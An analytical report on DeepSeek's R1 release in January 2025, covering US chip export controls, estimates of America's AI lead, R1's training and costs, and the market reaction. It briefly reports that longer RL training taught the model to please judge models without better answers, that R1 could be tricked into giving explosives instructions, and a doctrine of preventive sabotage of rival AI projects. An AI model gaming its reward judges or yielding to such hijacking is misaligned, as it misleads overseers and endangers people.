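# DeepSeek R1 as a test of how states react to a rival's surprise progress in AI

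## What Washington believed about Chinese AI before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. In mathematics, logic and programming it came close to o1, which the American company OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for a small fraction of what American companies spent. On 27 January alarmed investors sold shares in Nvidia, the American designer of most of the world's AI chips. The shares fell almost 17 per cent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value (Kahn 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). The US government had restricted sales of such chips to China for more than two years, and people in Washington began to argue over whether the restrictions had failed. Some scholars of international security fear that a surprise of this kind could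 one day lead a state to attack a rival's AI industry. The American reaction to R1 offers some evidence on whether they are right.

### Models, chips and the belief in compute

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Training sets the values of billions of numbers in the model, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and sold access over the internet. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight, and its developer cannot take it back because other people can keep running their copies. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model under the permissive MIT licence, according to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

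A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so the label passes to new models every few months. A reasoning model is trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI started this line of work with o1, which it trained using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's engineers found that o1 did better when it had more time, and so more computing power, to work on a question. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes R1 as the first publicly released model with similar reasoning ability.

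The American assessment of Chinese AI rested on compute, the chips and chip-hours used to train and run AI models. The policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the usual argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Over the past decade, developers have found that large neural networks with a great deal of data and compute outperform systems built on hand-coded human knowledge. If that is so, the company with more good chips can train bigger models and run more experiments, and a clever idea does not keep a poorer competitor ahead for long. Reasoning models strengthened the argument because they need extra compute to answer questions as well as to train.

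The United States appeared to be in a strong position in AI chips. Elon Musk's company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, as Kahn noted, whereas DeepSeek reported having 10,000 older A100s, obtained before the export controls. American-designed chips also made up more than 90 per cent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run their work on its chips, made it harder to change supplier, because customers who did so had to solve again many problems that CUDA already solved. Washington therefore believed that access to chips determined which country led in AI, and that it could control that access.

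### The export controls up to 19 January 2025

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, required a licence for the sale of advanced AI chips to China and said it would refuse most applications by default. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, faster planning for the Chinese armed forces, and the surveillance of citizens as reasons. It also cited China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

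According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the control covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted chips for data centres. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that must constantly swap results, and a slow link leaves fast processors idle. A powerful chip for a games console, which works alone, stayed legal to export.

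Besides finished chips, BIS restricted the machines that make advanced chips and the American components for those machines. It also forbade Americans to support advanced chip production in China without a licence, and tightened the rules for 28 Chinese bodies already on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Foreign factories that relied on American tools could no longer make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. CSIS described the policy as "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry". Few observers who agreed would have expected a Chinese company to match a leading American model in little more than two years.

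Nvidia quickly found that it could comply by slowing only the link, because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market as versions of its A100 and H100, with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on which R1 was built using the H800. BIS later concluded that its first rules had let China buy chips nearly as good for training as the best ones, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

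In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed from its test for restricted chips, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the link. The new test measured a chip's total processing performance and its performance for a given area of silicon. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they operated. In the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS defended the speed with which it had issued the original rule, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the update as a warning to chip designers not to bother building for China, since "the rules will catch up".

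Despite the export controls, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which it announced in November 2023. The H20 was a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores, but its fast, high-bandwidth memory made it well suited to inference, which means running a trained model. It was legal to sell to China when R1 came out. Because the control was written around training, China could still buy a good chip for inference, which reasoning models had just made more important.

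In December 2024, BIS restricted the sale to China of every generation of high-bandwidth memory then in production, added 140 organisations to the Entity List and tightened the limits on chipmaking tools. The main target was Huawei, whose Ascend AI processors depended wholly on memory from South Korea. But the Western press had reported the plan six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile memory, as Rhodium Group observed.

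The last and widest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025, one week before R1. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) counted it among the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies. BIS divided countries into three groups: the United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips freely, China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusal, and almost everyone else faced caps on total computing power or had to buy through approved data centres. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips, or renting time on them, in third countries. BIS also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed American models but exempted open ones, as Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported.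 Most of these provisions were not due to take effect until May, and none could stop a Chinese company from releasing its own weights.

### Estimates of the American lead

Confidence in the US lead was highest in 2023 and early 2024. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the Senate intelligence committee that Americans overrated China because they counted inventions. He argued that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread new technology through its economy. By May 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who advised the US government on AI, had put the lead at two or three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He told Bloomberg that this was "an eternity" in his world (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on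 US-China AI competition*).

Schmidt then changed his mind. In November, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he believed China had assembled enough chips to compete. He also warned that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal, because the first country with AI able to do scientific research would pull away from the rest. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he withdrew his earlier estimate in another Bloomberg interview, saying "I'm now wrong" and citing new Chinese language models that rivalled the best American ones.

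By January 2025 the official estimate of the American lead was lower as well. A senior White House official briefing reporters on the Diffusion Rule said estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and called American leadership fragile, according to Defense One (2025). The official said that "every minute counts" and that China would stockpile American hardware if the incoming Trump administration froze the controls. That week Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, described a narrower aim for the chip controls than BIS had given in 2022, and one whose failure would be easier to see. He said the controls had all been about impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States, according to The National's *US Commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025).

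The people making these judgements had a stake in them, since officials presenting a new control have reason to describe the lead as both real and in danger. Still, the judgements moved in one direction, and they show that R1 did not overturn a settled belief in a lead of several years. In reasoning models, the gap between o1 and R1 was about four months, shorter than the low end of the official range. One product is a poor measure of a country's whole position, however, and the circumstances of the release did most to upset expectations, because a little-known startup was the first of OpenAI's competitors to produce such a model, apparently with modest hardware.

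According to Rhodium Group, BIS officials also believed that Chinese companies could keep up only while everyone used chips of similar age. They expected China to fall behind once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, filled American data centres. Blackwell servers had only begun to arrive in late 2024, so R1 came too early to refute this theory. It did weaken the simpler view that China already had too few chips to compete.

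### Preventive war and two expectations about surprise

A state wages preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it pre-empts when it thinks an attack is imminent. A government that bombs airfields because it sees enemy aircraft loading for a raid is pre-empting, while one that bombs a rival's factories because they would make the rival unbeatable in ten years is waging preventive war. The distinction matters for AI because a new model is rarely a sign that an attack is about to begin, so a state that used force over one would most likely be acting on a forecast of its rival's future strength.

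A state could respond militarily to a rival's AI effort without invading, through threats, the readying of forces, sabotage or a destructive cyberattack. In early March 2025, about six weeks after R1, Schmidt and two co-authors proposed a doctrine they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fortune (2025) reported that under this doctrine, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face "preventive sabotage" by its rivals. The threat of sabotage would deter such bids much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

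Whether a surprise makes such action more likely depends on how uncertainty affects leaders. One view is that it makes them wait. A government that cannot tell how far its rival has come cannot know whether an attack is necessary, or which laboratories and data centres it would have to destroy. War would do immediate harm to prevent a danger that may not exist, so leaders gather information and choose steps they can reverse.

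The contrary expectation is that uncertainty makes leaders assume the worst and act early. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, draws this from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When governments cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive or offensive, they prepare for the more dangerous possibility, and striking soon can look more rational than facing a stronger enemy later. She thinks AI is especially prone to this because progress sits in code, data and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot count as they count missiles. Karl Mueller adds that leaders might attack even if they were wrong to believe that a rival was close to being able to disarm them. Kreps's historical example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow produced repeated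 crises. The example also gives some support to the opposing view, since the two powers never went to war with each other.

The two expectations predict different behaviour after a surprise. If uncertainty makes leaders wait, we should see officials ask for assessments, dispute how good the rival's system really is, and turn to investment or trade rules that they can later undo, while military posture stays the same. If uncertainty makes leaders assume the worst, we should see them plan around the most alarming estimate before anyone has checked it, then issue ultimatums, declare red lines, put forces on alert or attack computing facilities. Tighter export controls fit either account, because a cautious government may choose them as a hedge with few drawbacks and a frightened one may use them to slow a rival's progress without force.

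James Fearon argues in the same collection that no advantage from AI would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed equal, so Washington might hold back from China even if it feared the worst. Open threats are also more likely than covert operations to appear in the public record, and Mueller warns that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might never come to light.

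## What DeepSeek released, what it claimed and what later checks found

In January 2025, most of what outsiders believed about R1 came from DeepSeek itself. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading, had set up the company in May 2023 and funded it because outside investors saw no business in it. By the time of R1 it had about 150 employees, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek published a general-purpose model, V3, at the end of December 2024 and R1 within four weeks, each with a long technical paper. Anyone could download and test the models, but nobody outside the company could inspect its accounts, its stock of chips or its training text, and the longest disputes about R1 have been over those.

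### V3 and its mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at a time. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token, but V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called routed experts. A quick calculation scores all of them for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One further expert handles every token. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calculated soon after R1's release that the routed experts hold about 653 billion of the parameters. This design gives V3 much of the capacity of a very large model while requiring only the arithmetic of a far smaller one.

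Such models are hard to train. If the routing favours a few experts, those become a bottleneck while the rest learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, which can make the model worse at its main job. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert had too much work and raising it when it had too little, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens constantly have to travel between chips, which was difficult on the H800 because of its slowed link. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating. They also arranged the routing so that experts close together in the network tended to work on the same tokens, as Epoch AI explained.

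V3 also saves memory. While answering a question, a model keeps a record of the earlier parts of the conversation, and V3 compresses this record. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93 per cent per query, which makes the model cheaper to run for customers. Most of these ideas were older than V3, so people who had followed DeepSeek closely had less reason for surprise than investors did. DeepSeek had published the compression method with its previous model in the middle of 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces the mixture of experts back to Google's translation models of 2020.

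### How DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model

DeepSeek's researchers described their method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version with a long supplement, appeared in Nature that September.

The work began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. Developers usually show a model many worked examples before starting reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. DeepSeek skipped the examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the raw version of V3, on the hypothesis that human examples would limit what the model could discover. At each step the engineers gave the model 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic, chosen because a program could check the answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, giving its reasoning before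 its conclusion. The program rewarded answers for being correct and for keeping to this format, but not for the quality of their reasoning.

To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used a method of its own, group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is

A = (r − m) / s

where r is its reward, m is the average reward in the group of 16 and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training step makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. A cap limits how much any single step can change the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the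 model from drifting far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. The more common method, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional model of about the same size to predict rewards, so DeepSeek's version saves a good deal of memory and computation.

If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The recipe therefore works only on a base model that can already solve some hard problems by luck. For this reason, Epoch AI thought most of the difficulty had been in building V3.

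Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presented this as a model teaching itself to reason, but some of its own details make the result less dramatic. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer. V3's original training had also included a large amount of worked mathematics and code, so the rewards may mostly have brought out habits it had learned there.

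R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. DeepSeek used four more stages to build the model it released.

1. The team collected a few thousand readable worked solutions, starting from correct answers by R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. The raw V3 then trained on these examples.
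2. A round of reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward for staying in the language of the question.
3. The resulting model wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions. The team kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added some 200,000 ordinary examples, such as writing and translation, and trained the raw V3 afresh on the whole set.
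4. In a last round of reinforcement learning, models that DeepSeek had trained to judge helpfulness and safety supplied part of the reward. The team used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to please the judges without giving better answers.

Making the model's output more readable at first lowered its AIME score, from 77.9 per cent for R1-Zero to 59.0 after the first of these stages. Later stages raised it to 74.0, then 78.1, and then 79.8 for the finished R1.

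Finally, DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to train six much smaller open-weight models from the Qwen family, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Llama family, developed by the American company Meta. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is known as distillation. The larger models did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematical and coding tasks, according to Mercer and colleagues. R1's abilities could therefore spread to people without a data centre. DeepSeek had also publicly demonstrated the technique that OpenAI would soon accuse it of using.

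### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The table gives the Nature supplement's results for both models. All are percentages except the Codeforces figures, which are competitor ratings.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
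| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning over documents | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 are level on mathematics and close on most programming tests, but o1 is clearly ahead on science questions, code editing and, above all, factual knowledge. o1 did better on six of the eleven results, counting the Codeforces percentile that DeepSeek also reported. Patel and colleagues accused DeepSeek of leaving out the tests on which it did not lead, but the table does not support this. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish the tests on which they do well.

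DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The scores could also be off because V3's training text included web pages from as late as July 2024, which might have contained some test questions. DeepSeek removed every passage that shared ten consecutive words with a test, but admitted that this could not catch paraphrases.

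The difference in price was far larger. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. That made o1-preview about 27 times as expensive. Many people took the gap as a measure of DeepSeek's greater efficiency, but Epoch AI thought it came mostly from OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and charged less for it. Because R1's weights were public, any company with suitable chips could offer the model too, and this competition kept the price near the cost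 of renting the hardware.

### Where the $5.576 million comes from

The widely quoted cost of R1 is actually for V3, and it covers only chip time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Each trillion tokens of text took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek added the hours spent on extending the length of text V3 could handle and on final tuning, then multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It did not disclose how much computing R1 had needed until the Nature version of the R1 paper appeared, eight months after the model's release.

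| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Reasoning stage, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

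The two totals add up to $5.87 million. DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the V3 figure left out earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, abandoned attempts and the purchase of chips, which DeepSeek needed because it mostly ran its own data centres instead of renting by the hour. A team spent several months on V3's memory compression alone. The $294,000 omits DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. Patel and colleagues compared treating the V3 figure as the full cost to mistaking one line in a product's bill of materials for the price of the whole product.

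Outsiders could check whether the reported chip-hours were physically plausible. Epoch AI estimated that the training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by multiplying V3's 37 billion active parameters by the 14.8 trillion tokens and by six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in the run's roughly 55 days at only 23 per cent of their maximum speed. A company hiding chip-hours would be more likely to report too few for the job, and Epoch AI remarked that the puzzle was why the run had cost so much. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, also found the figure plausible for the final run. Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training text, although 14.8 trillion tokens is normal for a model of this size.

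The cost of the reasoning stage was harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million but warned that it was unsure how many answers the model had written at each step. It had assumed 65,536, and the true number turned out to be 512. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left the amount out because it would reveal more chips than the company wished to admit. DeepSeek later said that R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s and R1 took about 80 more on the same chips, which a company of its size could easily have managed. The referees at Nature could judge whether that was reasonable for the method, but they could not audit the company's machines.

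V3's $5.6 million is best compared with estimates of other models' computing costs. Taboga quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which estimates $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 was very cheap by that standard, partly because it came later. According to Patel and colleagues, the computing needed for a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and at that rate its $79 million would have fallen to about $7 million. The calculation is rough, and V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, but it suggests that DeepSeek's figure was close to the existing trend. Comparing $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies was a mistake. Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was raising billions because it also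 had to pay for research, staff and the chips that would run its customers' requests.

### How many chips, and which ones

Within days of the release, Alexandr Wang claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's restricted H100s. Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to American AI developers. If he was right, DeepSeek had broken or evaded the export controls on a large scale, and its account of doing more with less was false.

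Stratechery guessed, probably correctly, that Wang's number came from a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 but also the H800 and H20, which were made for China. On 31 January Patel and colleagues rejected the stronger claim, writing that 50,000 Hopper chips were "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

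Patel and colleagues themselves estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with further orders for H20s, on top of the 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. The H800s and H100s total 20,000, so most of the remaining Hopper chips would have to be H20s. Patel and colleagues put the cost of all the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared this equipment and used it for trading, research and serving customers as well as training, so $1.6 billion is no better an estimate of R1's cost than $5.6 million. But the estimates do show that DeepSeek was well equipped and that High-Flyer had been buying chips for years.

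SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, and it published these numbers as its own estimates, without documents that outsiders could check. DeepSeek had good reason not to disclose any H100s it had. The only evidence that it had 50,000 is Wang's statement, and the evidence against that figure comes from SemiAnalysis, whose count he had probably misread. It is still unclear whether DeepSeek had 10,000. Even that number would mean that a Chinese company had obtained controlled chips in large numbers or was using them in another country.

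### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had extracted knowledge from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data had come from those models. OpenAI's terms of service forbade such distillation. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the accusation, because a rival that had copied its models would look less impressive to investors and customers. When Mercer and colleagues wrote their paper in early February, nobody had published evidence confirming the accusation.

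DeepSeek answered in material accompanying the Nature article that V3's original training had used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and no text that the team had deliberately generated with other companies' models. It conceded that many of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 might have learned indirectly. It also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This denial does not rule out other contributions from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that would settle the matter.

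Copying would have been an efficient shortcut, because the 800,000 examples that turned V3 into a good reasoner are a small set by the field's standards. Epoch AI thought this explained why companies such as OpenAI might want to keep their models' reasoning secret. But o1 did not show users its full reasoning, which weakens the accusation of copying because DeepSeek had little reasoning to copy directly. DeepSeek could still have collected ordinary answers from OpenAI's other models.

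Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method give better evidence that the company had no need to copy. Mercer and colleagues describe a small-scale version that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported five days after R1's release. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on only 8,000 mathematics problems, with no worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, and its answers grew longer and began to include self-correction, as R1-Zero's had. The experiment shows that the method produces reasoning. It cannot show what DeepSeek's engineers did in private, and the Qwen model's training data may have included text from OpenAI's models found on the web, as V3's had.

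Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who had refereed the article, told the magazine he could not be completely sure that R1 had not used OpenAI's examples, but he thought replications had shown that the training recipe did not require them. Most probably, V3 absorbed some OpenAI text from the web, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the rest of R1's ability. Deliberate distillation remains possible, but there is little public evidence for it.

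### The American government's evaluation

The US government published the results of its own tests on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

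NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The American models did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest leads in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier than the American ones to hijack into following malicious instructions, and that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

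CAISI's sponsors had an obvious stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of foreign models, and the report referred to "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also enforces the chip controls, called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). This stake does not make the measurements wrong, but it does affect what can be concluded from them. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so comparing it with R1 shows how the models stood that autumn and cannot show that people had misjudged R1 in January.

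The finding on cost is compatible with DeepSeek's low prices, because a model with a low price per token can still cost more per finished task if it writes several times as much before it answers. OpenAI had also released cheaper models in the meantime. DeepSeek's own safety results partly agree with CAISI's. In *DeepSeek-R1* the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It warned that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. Results were much better with a separate filter that DeepSeek added to its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

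### How many months behind

The four-month gap between o1 and R1 applies to only one kind of model, at a time when catching up was unusually easy. Patel and colleagues explained that reinforcement learning on top of an existing model was new and gave large gains for little computing. They expected the gap to grow once the leading companies applied much more computing to the method. OpenAI had already shown results for a considerably stronger model, o3, and released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January.

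Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories, based on V3 and on how much ability each company got from its computing power. This is the low end of the six to 18 months that the White House official had given a week before R1. The estimate is a best guess by researchers who had no model of their own to sell, and it concerns one company's efficiency. A laboratory six months behind by this measure could fall further back if it had far fewer chips, so the estimate does not refute the American belief in the importance of computing power.

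The later evidence measures the gap in test scores. CAISI's results in September 2025 showed an American lead on nearly every benchmark but did not express it as time. According to Taboga, by the middle of 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, was about five points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 and came third overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Converting points into months requires a measure of how quickly the leaders' scores are rising. The scores also cover only released models, and a laboratory may keep a better one to itself for some time. Still, a Chinese model's third place eighteen months after R1 is hard to reconcile with an American lead of several years.

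### What lasted of the first impression

DeepSeek's claim that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in programming has held up, and so has the method it used to train the model. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Nobody has produced good evidence that DeepSeek understated the chip-hours of its final training runs.

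People exaggerated how isolated the achievement was and how little it had cost. Google had already released a reasoning model, which qualifies Rhodium Group's description of R1 as the first public model with abilities like o1's. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model with a similar mathematics score, on the same day as R1. Five days earlier, the Chinese company iFlytek had announced a reasoning model that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese computing platforms. DeepSeek was a capable laboratory with hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware, and it had joined several others in reproducing an idea that OpenAI had shown to be possible, rather than overtaking a rich industry as a small startup with $6 million.

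DeepSeek's total spending, its stock of controlled chips and its reliance on OpenAI's models are still in dispute. A foreign government needs this information to judge how strong a rival will become. In January 2025 American officials could find out within days how well R1 solved equations, but they had to guess whether DeepSeek had built the model despite the export controls or by getting around them.

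## The market reaction of January 2025 and its reversal

Most of what alarmed investors on 27 January had been public for at least a week, and the $5.6 million figure for V3 had been public for about a month. American exchanges were closed for a public holiday on the day R1 was released, so investors could first trade on the news on Tuesday 21 January. AI shares then rose, and they rallied sharply on Wednesday after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure backed by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). On Friday Meta said it would raise its 2025 capital spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares reached a record, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout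 is largest in market history*.

### Why the fall came a week late

American Google searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the day of the release, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January, according to *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025). On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The same day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Investors began selling shares in Asia on Monday morning, and the selling spread to Europe and then to New York when its exchanges opened.

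Taboga attributes the delay to the time that adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate. This is plausible because few fund managers can judge a score on a mathematics test, while an app ranking is easy to understand. Even an investor who understood R1 at once had little reason to sell until others seemed likely to. The study *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* also puts the peak of public attention at 27 January. However, that date was chosen partly because of the market's fall, so the study cannot show whether the peak in attention or the fall came first.

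Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* suggests that traders sold because they had learned in advance of Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later that Monday. The article questions why success with Nvidia's chips would count against Nvidia, and why Wall Street took a week to react. Nvidia's shares did not fall again after the announcement, as they might have if it had surprised traders. The article admits that it cannot prove the theory, and other prices that day fit it poorly. Apple's shares rose even though it depends on Taiwanese factories for its processors, and shares in companies that sell electricity to data centres fell further than Nvidia's. Rumours of tariffs may have added to the selling, but worry about demand for computing explains more of that day's price changes.

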